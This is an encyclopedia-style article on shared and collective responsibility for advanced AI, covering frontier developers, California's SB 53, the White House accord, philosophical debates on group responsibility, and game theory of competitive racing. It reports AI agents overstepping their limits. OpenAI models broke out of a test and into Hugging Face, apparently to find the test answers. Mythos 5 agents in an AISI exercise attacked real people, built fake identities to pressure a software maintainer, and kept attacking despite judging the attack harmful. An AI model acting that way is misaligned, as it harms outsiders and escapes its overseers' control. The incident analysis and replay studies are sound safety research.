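# Shared responsibility for advanced AI: collective duties, published ethical frameworks and oversight

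## Who develops advanced AI and what shared responsibility means

Shared responsibility for advanced AI is the idea that several parties, not just the company that built a system, share a duty to keep the most capable AI systems safe and must answer for the harm those systems cause. These parties include the companies that train the systems, their suppliers and customers, and governments. Supporters have proposed common safety rules, outside inspection, and agreements under which competitors would slow down together. Some opponents hold that each company should answer for its own products, because when everyone shares a duty, soon no one takes responsibility for it. Others think voluntary sharing is far too weak and want binding law or a ban on the most dangerous work.

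### The systems and the companies that build them

"Advanced AI" has no settled definition. As of late 2026, people mostly use the term for general-purpose models, which learn from huge amounts of text and other data and can write, program and work through problems in most fields. Many now run as agents, which means a person sets a goal and the software works toward it over many steps, operating other programs to do so.

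Advanced AI models can already break into computers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, ran a controlled test with GLM 5.3, a model whose weights (the numbers that make it work) anyone can download. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the model studied security patches for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users, and worked backwards from them to attacks on six versions of the browser, at about $1,000 each. OpenAI has described a case with no human attacker. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, OpenAI's models reached the internet through a previously unknown software flaw during one of the company's own hacking tests and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently because the answers to the test might be there.

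California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), uses computing power to define who develops advanced AI. It covers any "frontier model", meaning a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. Later rounds of training on top of an existing model count towards the total. Whoever trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. Heavier duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million the year before. Because computing power is only a stand-in for what a model can do, a state department must recommend each year from 2027 whether the definitions need to change.

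The best-known developers are far above the revenue threshold. In *An update on AI's most important number*, Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026) put OpenAI's revenue at over $40 billion a year in August 2026, extrapolating from recent months, and Anthropic's at a reported $65 billion. Costs are on the same scale. According to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

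Few organisations can afford to develop frontier AI. Those in the United States include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. The leading Chinese developers are Moonshot AI, Z.ai (which makes the GLM models), Alibaba and DeepSeek. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) places all four high on public leaderboards. Bogaart and colleagues estimate that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10% to China.

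### Everyone else who has a hand in it

Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose model, and a software firm builds it into an assistant for pharmacies. A pharmacy chain installs the assistant to draft replies to customers, with a pharmacist approving each one. A customer asks whether two medicines are safe to take together. The draft reply is yes. The pharmacist approves it, and the customer takes both medicines and ends up in hospital.

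*Advanced AI Governance*, a review of the research literature, lists the actors that shape advanced AI, including developers, suppliers of chips and digital services, universities, states, standard-setting and international organisations, campaigners, the media and the public.

The developer's researchers chose the training data and ran the tests. Suppose one of them noticed that the model was unreliable on drug interactions, and managers released it anyway with a warning deep in the documentation. The board appointed those managers and could have asked them about the test results.

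Investors paid for the training and want a return, but they can also give developers a reason to be candid. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic warned buyers in its share prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay its own listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". In the same week, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

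Chip suppliers are the furthest from the people who use AI, but advanced AI models depend on their chips. When President Trump gathered technology executives in September 2026 to sign a voluntary safety pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the chip designer Nvidia signed alongside five developers. According to Hindustan Times, in *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, those who attended but did not sign included the heads of Microsoft and the chip designer AMD, and the founder of Amazon.

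The businesses that deploy the model come next. The software firm picked this model over others and never read the warning. The pharmacy chain decided how many replies each pharmacist must approve in an hour. Governments license the pharmacists, write the laws on AI, and use such systems themselves. The customer typed the question and may have left out the dose.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

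All of these parties are responsible for the customer's injury in some sense, so calling any one of them responsible tells us little. *Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) analyses the sentence "actor A is responsible for occurrence O", building on the work of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. The discussion below draws on this analysis but uses the word "accountability" differently.

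Causal responsibility means having been a cause of what happened, though not necessarily the only or main one. Porter and colleagues suggest a test from legal theory, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the result. In the pharmacy, the model's error, the missing check against a drug database, the pharmacist's approval and the customer's decision to take both medicines were together enough to put the customer in hospital. If any one had been absent, the rest would not have been enough, so each was a cause. The chips and the assistant itself also pass the test, since things and events can be causes as well as people. The test is easy to meet, so almost everyone in the story has some causal responsibility.

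Moral responsibility requires more, and it can concern the past or the future. Responsibility for the past means being answerable, and perhaps to blame, for something that has happened. Porter and colleagues set three conditions for calling an outcome a person's own doing: the person was a cause of it, could in practice have chosen otherwise, and could reasonably have foreseen it. Blame also requires that the person fell short of a duty or of ordinary care for others. The managers who read the test results and released the model meet all four conditions. The researcher who reported the problem was also a cause of the injury, but did what the job required. The chip designer could not have foreseen it. Porter and colleagues argue that an AI system, such as the assistant, cannot be morally responsible at all because it cannot choose not to act as it does. Sorting people this way becomes very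 hard when hundreds of them each contributed a little, which philosophers call the problem of many hands.

Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to prevent or repair a harm, whoever caused it. Once the developer hears about the customer in hospital, it ought to correct the model and warn other pharmacies, even if an inquiry later finds one pharmacist entirely at fault. Such duties often come with a role, and people can assign them badly. Porter and colleagues say a duty should be clear, suited to its setting, achievable, and compatible with the person's other duties. No pharmacist could carry out a duty to approve four hundred replies in a shift. Porter and colleagues give the similar example of expecting the person in a self-driving car to take over in an instant.

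In writing on government and institutions, accountability usually means a relationship in which one party has to explain its conduct and another can question it, judge the answer and react. The pharmacy chain is accountable to the regulator, which can demand its records and suspend its licence. A frank blog post by the developer about what went wrong would be an explanation, but if no reader can do anything about it, the developer has not been accountable to anybody. Porter and colleagues instead use the word to mean being open to deserved blame, and people who read both literatures can easily miss the difference.

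Legal liability means that the law can punish someone or make them pay. For negligence, the most common civil claim in English-speaking countries, a court would ask whether the pharmacy chain owed the customer a duty of care, whether it breached that duty, whether the breach caused the injury, and whether the injury was of a kind the duty covers. Crimes usually also require a guilty state of mind. Legal liability doesn't always match moral responsibility. An employer may have to pay for an employee's carelessness without having been careless itself, and people who share the blame for a harm may not be held liable. After an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors did not charge Uber's self-driving unit, though investigators had documented engineering failures there. Porter and colleagues accept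 that the driver was negligent but object that she alone carried the criminal liability.

The four senses of responsibility depend on one another, but being responsible in one sense does not guarantee being responsible in the next. Porter and colleagues treat having been a cause as necessary for blame and liability, but never sufficient. People forget this so easily that NHS England, which runs the health service in England, advises patient-safety investigators to avoid the word "cause" altogether, because staff hear it as an accusation.

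### Rule, disclosure, check, consequence

Most proposals for governing AI developers try to turn a forward-looking duty into accountability. This requires someone to write a rule, the developer to disclose what it has done, someone other than the developer to check the disclosure, and breaches to have consequences.

In the pharmacy case, the rule might be that no model may answer questions about medicines unless it gets at least 999 out of 1,000 test questions right. The developer publishes its model's score, an outside laboratory repeats the test, and a model that fails stays off the market. Without the rule, there is no standard for judging the score. If the developer discloses nothing, the laboratory does not know which claim to test, and the pharmacies do not know that there is anything to ask about. Without the outside test, the pharmacies have only the developer's report of a test it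 wrote and graded itself. And if there is no penalty for breaking the rule, the developer can publish a failing score, have the laboratory confirm it, and still sell the model.

In practice, some parts of a shared responsibility arrangement tend to be stronger than others. California's act requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, and to publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model. Civil penalties enforce these duties. The provisions on outside checks are weaker, because the developer must describe its approach to using outside assessors and state how far they took part, but does not have to give them access.

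The White House Accord is weaker on both outside evaluation and enforcement. The companies promise to work with an outside evaluator, but Business Standard notes in *US AI accord* that the text establishes no common auditor or single testing method. The pledge itself is, as Hindustan Times puts it, "not legally enforceable", but other laws may still apply. The law firm Arnold & Porter warns in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that a signatory that departs from its public commitments could face claims for deceptive practices, or action by the Securities and Exchange Commission if it has misled its shareholders.

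### One company at a time, or all together

The accord also contains the plainest statement of one side of the central dispute: "Every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" (quoted by IANS in *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*). This assigns forward-looking responsibility to each company separately. Arnold & Porter explain that "super intelligence" is the federal government's new term for AI, introduced by an executive order the same day and, for now, with the same legal meaning. Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the signatories for "accepting responsibility". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who signed, called the accord only "a start".

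Amodei had also signed *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies. The signatories write that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" AI progress, and they ask the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing it. The Decoder summarizes this as a claim that no company or country can slow down alone, which is stronger than the statement itself, since a company under pressure may still choose whether to give way. Some signatories go further in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI, for example, writes that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

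A person can hold both positions, as Amodei's two signatures show. People disagree about whether the duties each company owes separately are enough. They may well be enough for a danger like the pharmacy assistant, because the maker of the faulty product can fix it. The staff statement concerns a different danger, that AI research will automate itself and the whole field will move faster than anyone can understand or control the results. That danger would remain even if every company kept every promise about its own models. The best argument for separate duties is accountability. A regulator or a court can question a named company about a named product, but it is much less clear whom they would summon if the duty belonged to an industry.

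The people who signed the staff statement also disagree on a remedy. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, would like the developers to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. Sawyer signed anyway, reasoning that a plan made in advance is better than a panicked response to a crisis.

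## Can a group be responsible, and should it be?

Philosophers have argued for more than a century about whether a group can be responsible for anything or only its members can, and the idea that a whole industry could owe a duty raises that question. Collective responsibility, as philosophers use the term, belongs to a group as a group, so a company could be to blame for a disaster even if nobody who worked there was. They often use "shared responsibility" more narrowly than politicians and companies do, to mean the responsibility each member bears because of their own part in the harm. A call to share responsibility for AI could mean either.

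The sinking of the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which killed almost 200 people on its way from Zeebrugge to Dover in 1987, is a common test case for group responsibility. *Group Responsibility* (List, 2019) recounts that an inquiry found very bad safety standards at the operating company, Townsend Thoresen, yet nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that matched the deaths. The legal process focused on finding a liable individual and in effect treated the sinking as bad luck. An individualist accepts this result, because if investigators examine everybody's conduct and find only faults that seem too small for the harm, there is no more blame to assign. A collectivist replies that this leaves out the company's own responsibility.

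Christian List is a collectivist, but he warns against concluding that groups can be responsible just because individualism may leave gaps in responsibility that we dislike. He imagines a freak surge of pedestrians in a town centre that injures several people, although the walkers, the police and the council did nothing wrong. Nobody is to blame, and treating the crowd as guilty would not help. So anyone who wants to blame the ferry company has to show how it differs from the crowd.

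### The case against

The sociologist Max Weber argued in 1914 that we cannot distinguish a group's action from many people doing the same thing. He added that groups cannot act, because action requires intention and groups cannot think or form intentions. R. S. Downie made a moral version of the argument in 1969, writing that collectives "do not have moral faults, since they don't make moral choices". On this view, only the people at the ferry company, whether one or twenty, could have made a bad choice. Jan Narveson (2002) allowed that we can call a company guilty as a figure of speech, but held that only individuals can literally bear full responsibility. Marion Smiley collects these arguments in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005).

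H. D. Lewis, writing in 1948 with German guilt for Nazi crimes in mind, called collective responsibility "barbarous" on the grounds that people are guilty only over conduct that they themselves thought wrong. Stephen Sverdlik (1987) argued that it is unfair to blame people for a result they did not intend, whether one person or many produced it. Taken literally, Sverdlik's argument would rule out blaming people for carelessness, which we do all the time, and would excuse everyone at the ferry company, since nobody there intended the deaths. Lewis's standard would also excuse anyone who never stopped to ask whether what they were doing was wrong.

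The fairness argument is mostly about members. A collectivist can agree that it is wrong to blame a deckhand for the directors' neglect and still blame the company, provided the blame stops with the company. In practice it may not, because a fine on a company comes out of its shareholders' money, and employees can lose their jobs as a result.

Another worry is that blaming the group lets its members off. Managers can agree that "the company" failed without any of them being held responsible. Whether this happens is partly an empirical question, and psychologists have run experiments on how people behave when they share a decision. Mark Reiff (2008) has a different concern, that people who take collective blame to heart will expect punishment even when they have behaved correctly, so the threat of punishment will give them no reason to behave. Reiff also thinks that belief in collective guilt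 made some of the worst crimes in history easier to commit, including the genocide in Rwanda, because each side in a conflict can present revenge as justice. These are reasons to be cautious about blaming groups, even if some groups deserve it.

### How an organisation can be an agent

Peter French (1984) answered the sceptics by pointing to how organisations work. He distinguishes an aggregate, which is merely a collection of people, from a conglomerate, which is an organisation whose identity does not depend on exactly who belongs to it. A company is a conglomerate. It has procedures for choosing a course of action, defined roles that let some people exercise its powers, and stricter standards of conduct for its staff than those that apply to other people. When a board follows the procedure and an officer carries out the result, French thinks the company has acted purposefully.

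French also argues from language. Only a group can disband, lose a football game or pass an amendment, so some true statements about groups can't be true of any one member and can't be translated into talk about individuals. But a crowd can disperse, which no single person can do, and nobody thinks dispersing makes it a moral agent.

List takes another route, building on earlier work with Philip Pettit, the philosopher who brought the ferry case into this debate. List defines an agent as something that has some representation of how things are, some goal for how they should be, and a capacity to act on the two together. Even a thermostat meets this definition. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as agents that pursue profit in light of their beliefs about the market, and some scholars of international relations treat states similarly. If we cannot explain a group's behaviour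 without treating it as an agent, List argues, we have good, though provisional, reason to think that it is one. A sceptic can reply that we don't need to treat groups as agents, because a historian with enough time and access might explain any company's decision by tracing who wrote what to whom. List assumes that this objection can be answered but does not answer it at length.

Responsibility takes more than agency, which is why nobody blames a thermostat for a cold house. According to List, a responsible agent must also be able to judge right and wrong and be guided by those judgements, have the information it needs or reasonable access to it, and have freedom and control over its choices. A company can meet the first condition by setting up the right procedures, such as a review with the power to stop a project, but whether a particular company has done so is a question of fact.

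Control is the hard part of the case for group responsibility. Smiley objects in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that List and Pettit never explain how a group, as distinct from its members, controls anything. They argue only that control is no more mysterious in a group than in a person. But they draw a useful distinction between kinds of cause. If a company pays bonuses for shipping on time and penalises delay, sooner or later somebody will cut a safety test short. List and Pettit call that employee an implementing cause, because the employee does the deed, and the company a programming cause, because it arranged things so that somebody would. On their account, both can be in control at once.

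Matthew Baddorf (2017) thinks companies cannot be accountable because they are not conscious, and only something conscious can be. List agrees that companies feel nothing, but thinks this affects whether they have rights for their own sake, not whether they must answer for what they do. The disagreement is partly about what blame is for. If we blame people in order to make them feel guilty, there is no point in blaming a company. But Neta Crawford, who writes about armies whose soldiers kill civilians, describes a punishment that an organisation can undergo, in which others force it to apologise, make amends, and change the rules of engagement or the weapons that led to the deaths.

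### A decision that the directors would not have made

The strongest reason to treat a group's judgement as its own is that it can differ from the judgements of the people in it. Suppose a developer's rules tell its three directors to hold a release if, and only if, the model is dangerous and its safeguards are inadequate. The directors disagree:

| | Is the model dangerous? | Are the safeguards inadequate? | Hold the release? |
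|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Two of the three directors think the model is dangerous, and two think the safeguards are inadequate. Under the rule, the board should therefore hold the release. Yet two of the three would release the model if asked directly. The board cannot follow the majority on all three questions without contradicting itself. It can vote on the two grounds and let the decision follow from them, which List calls the premise-based procedure, but then it holds the model against the wishes of most of its members. Or it can vote only on the outcome and release a model that most members consider dangerous and most consider badly protected, though the two majorities are not identical.

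The example is a simpler version of one List gives about a court. With a third question, the group can reach a decision that every member opposes. Suppose the rules instead allow a release if the model has passed its tests, its safeguards work, and staff can monitor it in use. Each director thinks a different one of these conditions fails. Every condition then passes by two votes to one, so under the premise-based procedure the group releases a model that all three directors would have kept back. If the model hurts someone, we cannot blame any director for favouring the release, because none did.

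List cites results showing that a group deciding several logically connected questions by majority vote cannot be sure of consistent answers. Better drafting won't remove this difficulty. A board that wants to stay consistent will sometimes have to overrule its own majority on one of the questions.

An individualist can reply that the directors knew how the board would combine their votes, saw the result, and let it stand. That seems right, and List mentions a similar argument, that someone who abstains for tactical reasons does not escape responsibility. But failing to object to a procedure is a smaller fault than releasing a dangerous model. If the directors are responsible only for failing to object, the company alone is responsible for the release.

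If five directors all vote to release an AI system, no single vote made a difference. The test of causation that Porter and colleagues suggest handles this case better than asking whether each vote changed the outcome. Any three of the five votes were enough for a majority, and within any such three, each vote was necessary, so by this test every director was a cause of the release.

### Many hands and an unexpected attack

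Boards keep minutes, but in larger undertakings it can be hard to find out who contributed what. Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about public officials. Helen Nissenbaum (1996) found the same difficulty in software, which teams write using parts made by other teams. She thought that people made matters worse by treating bugs as inevitable and blaming the computer.

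In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported a case involving many parties. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI staff ran a hacking exercise on simulated networks 122 times, using seven models. In 10 of those runs, AI agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations, 17 by agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source software project and set up fake online identities to press the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

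Anthropic had trained the model. The institute, as a trusted tester, could turn off the developers' filters against hacking, and did so to measure the models' full capabilities. It also left the internet on so that agents could download tools. In some runs somebody had set up the task incorrectly, and the agent wrongly concluded that it had to go outside the exercise to succeed. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction. Nobody was watching the runs live, but the institute's security team noticed odd traffic on 28 July and stopped the runs within an hour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) stressed that the lack of safeguards and the internet access were both deliberate.

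An individualist looking through this list for a person at fault would do best to start with the decision on internet access. The institute had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and, in its own words, "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. If revisiting it was somebody's job, that person fell short; otherwise the individualist has to blame whoever should have assigned the job, or nobody. List and French can say more simply that the institute fell short. It knew how fast models were improving, since measuring that is its work. It was free to choose its own settings, and it could have used its procedures to change its mind, as it did in August.

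In 2004 Andreas Matthias described a different problem, the responsibility gap. A machine that learns can behave in ways that its maker neither chose nor could predict, and Matthias argued that no person then has enough control over what it does to be responsible for it. Kiener (2025), in *AI and Responsibility*, gives the usual definition of the gap, in which nobody meets the two conditions for moral responsibility, control and knowledge. The July test looks like a good candidate for such a gap, because no one told the agent to deceive anybody and the institute wrote that it had not anticipated that agents would use the internet against real people.

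Evidence published in October weakens the claim about knowledge, but only for the future. AISI (2026) treats the incident as partly a failure of alignment, meaning that the model did not reliably act as intended or respect the limits set for it. Its researchers replayed the episode in simulation. They gave Mythos 5 a summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked it whether continuing would do harm. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. According to *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (The Indian Express, 2026), the researchers also rewrote the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, and the model attacked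 as often as before.

Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that in Anthropic's own analysis, Mythos 5 began the attack again in 83% of replays from a particular point in the run, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. A developer can test for a tendency that strong. But the analysts already knew the outcome of the run they replayed, so the replays do not show that anyone would have found the tendency beforehand.

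The October results also bear on whether the model itself could be responsible. Porter and colleagues rule that out for AI systems, while List sees no reason in principle why future machines could not be responsible. On List's conditions, an agent must be able to act on its judgements about right and wrong. Mythos 5 could make such a judgement when asked, but did not act on it. People also do things they know are wrong, so a single lapse would prove little. It is more telling that the model attacked just as often when there was evidence that the victim was real.

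Kiener denies that cases like this leave a gap, and holds that AI instead creates an abundance of responsibility, in which many agents are responsible for the harm and the practical difficulty is dealing with so many of them. The July test fits this description well. The institute controlled the settings, Anthropic shaped the model, and people at both knew that capable models sometimes take routes nobody intended. Whether that is enough depends on how strict the two conditions are. Nobody was responsible if responsibility requires control over the particular act, but several parties were if it is enough to control the circumstances and know that something of the kind might happen. We usually accept the looser standard elsewhere. For example, an owner who lets a dangerous dog loose in a park is to blame if it bites someone, even though the owner didn't choose the victim.

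Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the responsibility gap reduces to either the problem of many hands or the question of group agency, depending on what sort of agency one thinks AI has. If we treat Mythos 5 as a product, we have to divide fault among the people at two organisations who made it and ran it. If we think it is more than a product, we may have to stop looking for a responsible individual and ask whether some collective can answer for what happened. The older arguments about ferries and governments still apply in both cases.

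### A company, an industry, all of humanity

Most philosophers who accept group responsibility would apply it to a company or a government institute, since both can make decisions and carry them out. They disagree about looser groups. Joel Feinberg (1968) looked for solidarity, meaning that members care strongly about one another's interests. Larry May and Howard McGary hold that shared attitudes can be enough, so a privileged racial group may be collectively responsible for racism. French disagrees, arguing that such groups are not organised enough to act.

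An industry falls awkwardly between the two. Competing AI developers share many interests, but no board decides for all of them, and signing a joint pledge does not make them one agent. List distinguishes group agency from joint action, in which the only agents are the individual participants, as when several people carry furniture downstairs. The White House Accord is at most joint action.

Virginia Held (1970) offers a way to blame even a group like this. In one of Held's examples, retold in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility*, three strangers come upon a man trapped in a collapsed building with a bleeding leg. They don't agree on what to do first, so nobody ties a tourniquet. Held concludes that the three are responsible for failing to form a group that could decide. The entry objects that this blame is divided among the three people, leaving none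 for the group. It adds that the injured man needed only one person with good sense to help him, not a group decision.

The objection works for the tourniquet, which one person can tie, but less well where no single party can do what is needed. The institute described the settings in the July test, open internet access and disabled filters, as common practice in frontier AI evaluations. One careful tester could change its own settings but could not set a standard for the field. AI developers and testers are also not much like strangers in a street. Stanley Bates (1971) thought that even Held's pedestrians were less random than they looked, because they faced the same problem and could talk to one another.

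Violetta Igneski (2020) adds that a group's members must know, or be in a position where they should know, that the group can prevent the harm. Before the summer of 2026, developers and testers had a fair excuse under this condition. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had reached real computer systems through a wrongly configured outside test environment, and the institute's report followed on 4 August. If developers and testers still have no common standard after the next such incident, Held's charge will be much harder to answer.

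Humanity as a whole is the weakest candidate for group responsibility. Karl Jaspers thought that human solidarity makes each of us partly responsible for every injustice in the world, above all for crimes committed in our presence or with our knowledge. Critics answer that this separates responsibility from control. Narveson ranks groups by how freely people can join and leave them, and responsibility decreases with that freedom. Nobody chose to join humanity, and it has no procedure for making decisions, so when people say that humanity must handle AI carefully, the groups that could do it are states, companies and the bodies they set up.

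### What follows for members

Even if the ferry company was to blame, that did not make its cabin cleaners blameworthy. Held argued that an organised group's responsibility does not imply that any particular member is responsible, because the group's way of deciding comes between the group and its members. But members may still be responsible for their own actions. List counts those who knowingly and freely carried out the group's act, such as managers; those who authorised it, such as directors, owners and even regulators; and those who designed the organisation. At the institute, this would include the staff who chose the settings, the managers who approved them, and whoever decided that tests did not need live monitoring.

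The size of a group should not much affect how responsible each member is. Michael Zimmerman (1985) gives the example of several people who push a boulder off a cliff onto a car. If responsibility were a fixed amount divided among them, each would become less guilty whenever another person joined in. Zimmerman concludes that every willing participant is fully responsible, while Feinberg would grade responsibility by each person's contribution. Both reject the idea that an engineer becomes less responsible merely because the company hired more engineers.

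In another of Feinberg's examples, many people drive home drunk and one of them, by bad luck, hits somebody. Only that driver is guilty of the injury, but the others may be just as much at fault. Testers elsewhere who used the same settings as the institute are in a similar position, except that the institute, which was the unlucky one in July, injured nobody.

Most writers excuse group members who object to what the group does. McGary exempts anyone who dissociates themselves from the group by opposing its actions. Juha Räikkä (1997) is stricter and excuses dissenters only if their dissent lets them avoid supporting the system they oppose, which few manage. The AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* are a hard case for Räikkä's rule, because many of them presumably kept working on AI after signing. If the pace of AI progress turns out to be morally wrong, McGary's rule probably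 excuses them, but Räikkä's probably doesn't.

### A duty with no one's name on it

It is much easier to justify holding a group responsible for preventing future harm than blaming it for past harm. This forward-looking responsibility does not require a group mind or a bad intention. As Smiley explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the group only has to be able to do something and to take charge of getting it done. Robert Goodin (1998) defends the welfare state in this way, arguing that people make some duties collective because that is "the only realistic way" to carry them out.

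GitHub, which hosts the software project, took on some of the repair after the July test, although it had no part in setting up the test. It worked with the institute to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had contacted.

The weak point of forward-looking responsibility is that a group can have it without being able to act. Smiley stresses that it leaves the holder free to choose how to reach the goal. That is sensible for an institute or a company, but when the holder is "the AI community", there is no particular act that somebody failed to perform. Christian Neuhäuser (2014) points out that people's willingness to take on such duties depends partly on whether others do their fair share, so each party has a reason to wait for the rest.

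Igneski would start with individuals, whose own duties could lead them to organise the group. List would have the law ensure that somebody can be held responsible, by licensing powerful organisations in high-stakes settings only if they show that they have procedures that make them fit to answer for what they do. Under that rule, the ferry company should never have been allowed to run ferries if it could not answer for its conduct. For harm already done, some legal systems let a victim claim the whole loss from any one of the liable parties. List's proposal needs a state willing to refuse licences, and it covers one organisation at a time, so it would not by itself create a duty-holder for an industry.

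The institute's response to its own incident shows the difference. It promised to control internet access more tightly, monitor tests as they run, check that each task can be solved as intended, and audit past tests for similar behaviour. Anyone who wants to know whether it has kept those promises can ask the institute. It offered the same lessons to "other evaluators", but named nobody to check whether they had adopted them.

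## Why one careful developer may not be enough

Even if the UK AI Security Institute keeps every promise it made after the July test, only its own tests will be safer. A company that trains frontier models also faces competition. Being careful takes time and money, and a rival that spends neither may get ahead. The strategic case for acting together is that this pressure can make every company less careful than it would like to be, even if none of them is run by reckless people.

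Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, worked out the argument in detail in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They call development responsible if most people would tolerate the remaining risk of harm and accept the evidence used to estimate it. Meeting this standard may mean delaying a release or giving up a project.

### Why safety may not pay

Companies in most industries have reasons to make safe products. Customers avoid dangerous ones, victims sue, and regulators can fine a company or keep its product off the market. Askell and colleagues think each of these incentives is weaker for AI.

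Customers can avoid a dangerous product only if they can recognise it. Few can judge a complex model, just as few passengers can judge the software in an aircraft, and even the makers struggle to predict what their models will do. Waiting to see which models cause accidents is a poor way to learn about a danger that might be catastrophic or irreversible.

Lawsuits work best when the victim can show which company caused the harm and that company can pay. Some harms, such as a general loss of trust in online information, have too many contributors to trace to one developer. Others might be larger than the developer can pay for. A company worth $10 billion loses no more in a $100 billion disaster than in a $10 billion one, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no extra reason to prevent the bigger one. AI can also hurt people who never bought it, like the software maintainer whom Mythos 5 targeted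 in July, and companies tend to spend too little on preventing losses that fall on outsiders.

Regulators could make up for this, but they would have to understand a technology that its makers only partly understand, and companies can move to countries with looser rules. But Askell and colleagues point to drug companies, which also gain from being first yet don't usually skimp on safety. The paper's best explanation is that regulators, courts and customers have together made skimping too expensive. Competition is dangerous mainly where those pressures are missing.

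### When holding back pays

Askell and colleagues describe the result as a collective action problem, in which all companies would gain if they all kept to an acceptable level of safety work, but each has a reason not to. Companies that keep to that level can still compete on everything else.

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to hold back or race. Each number is the value of an outcome to A, and B faces the same choice with the roles reversed.

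| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4 | 0 |
| A races | 5 | 1 |

Suppose A thinks B will hold back with probability p. On average, holding back is then worth 4p to A, and racing is worth 5p + (1 − p) = 4p + 1. Racing is worth 1 more to A whatever B does, so A would race even if it were certain that B would not. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 4 each if both had held back.

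In general, if *a* is the value of holding back together, *b* of holding back alone, *c* of racing alone and *d* of racing together, holding back pays when

p × *a* + (1 − p) × *b* > p × *c* + (1 − p) × *d*.

The five factors that Askell and colleagues think favour cooperation correspond to the five quantities in this formula.

| Factor | What it means for A | Change in the example |
|---|---|---|
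| High trust | B is more likely to hold back | p rises |
| Shared upside | Holding back together is worth more | 4 rises |
| Low exposure | Holding back alone costs less | 0 rises |
| Low advantage | Racing alone gains less | 5 falls |
| Shared downside | Racing together is worth less | 1 falls |

With the original payoffs, racing is the better choice at every value of p, so trust alone can't help until something changes them. Suppose a law makes all developers publish results from the same safety tests. If B has passed and A has skipped the tests, customers can see the difference, and some will leave A. If neither has passed, customers have no better option. The law therefore reduces the lone racer's gain, say from 5 to 3, and leaves the other payoffs unchanged. Racing is now worth 2p + 1, and holding back is the better choice once p exceeds 1/2.

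Next, suppose the government prefers to buy from developers that have passed. If both have passed, they compete for its business as before, but a developer that holds back alone now has some income to offset the customers it loses. If that raises its payoff from 0 to 0.5, holding back is worth 3.5p + 0.5 and the threshold falls to 1/3, so each company needs less confidence that the other will hold back.

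A fine for skipping the tests is stronger, because a company pays it whether or not its rival is racing too. If the fine takes 2 off both racing payoffs in the original table, racing alone yields 3 and racing together yields −1. Holding back then yields 1 more than racing whatever the other company does, so neither company needs to trust the other.

Making companies afraid of what happens if they all race is less reliable. Suppose the outcome of racing together falls to −1 while the lone racer still gets 5. Holding back is now better for A only if p is *below* 1/2, so A should hold back if it expects B to race, and race if it expects B to hold back. Each company would like to convince the other that it will race. Askell and colleagues note that in games of this kind more trust makes restraint less attractive.

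Real companies make this choice repeatedly, which makes cooperation more likely. If racing once would end the rival's cooperation for good, A does better by holding back, even with the original numbers, as long as the chance of another round is always above one in four. But Askell and colleagues warn that very fast progress could make the contest more like a single game. That is one reason people worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors with little or no human involvement. If a company expects one such leap to settle everything, it has no future cooperation to lose by racing.

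The example leaves a lot out. Companies can hold back a little or a lot, and they can neglect safety without having decided to. Most importantly, A and B may each be unable to tell what the other is doing, and then neither can reward the other's restraint or punish the lack of it.

### A close race with many runners

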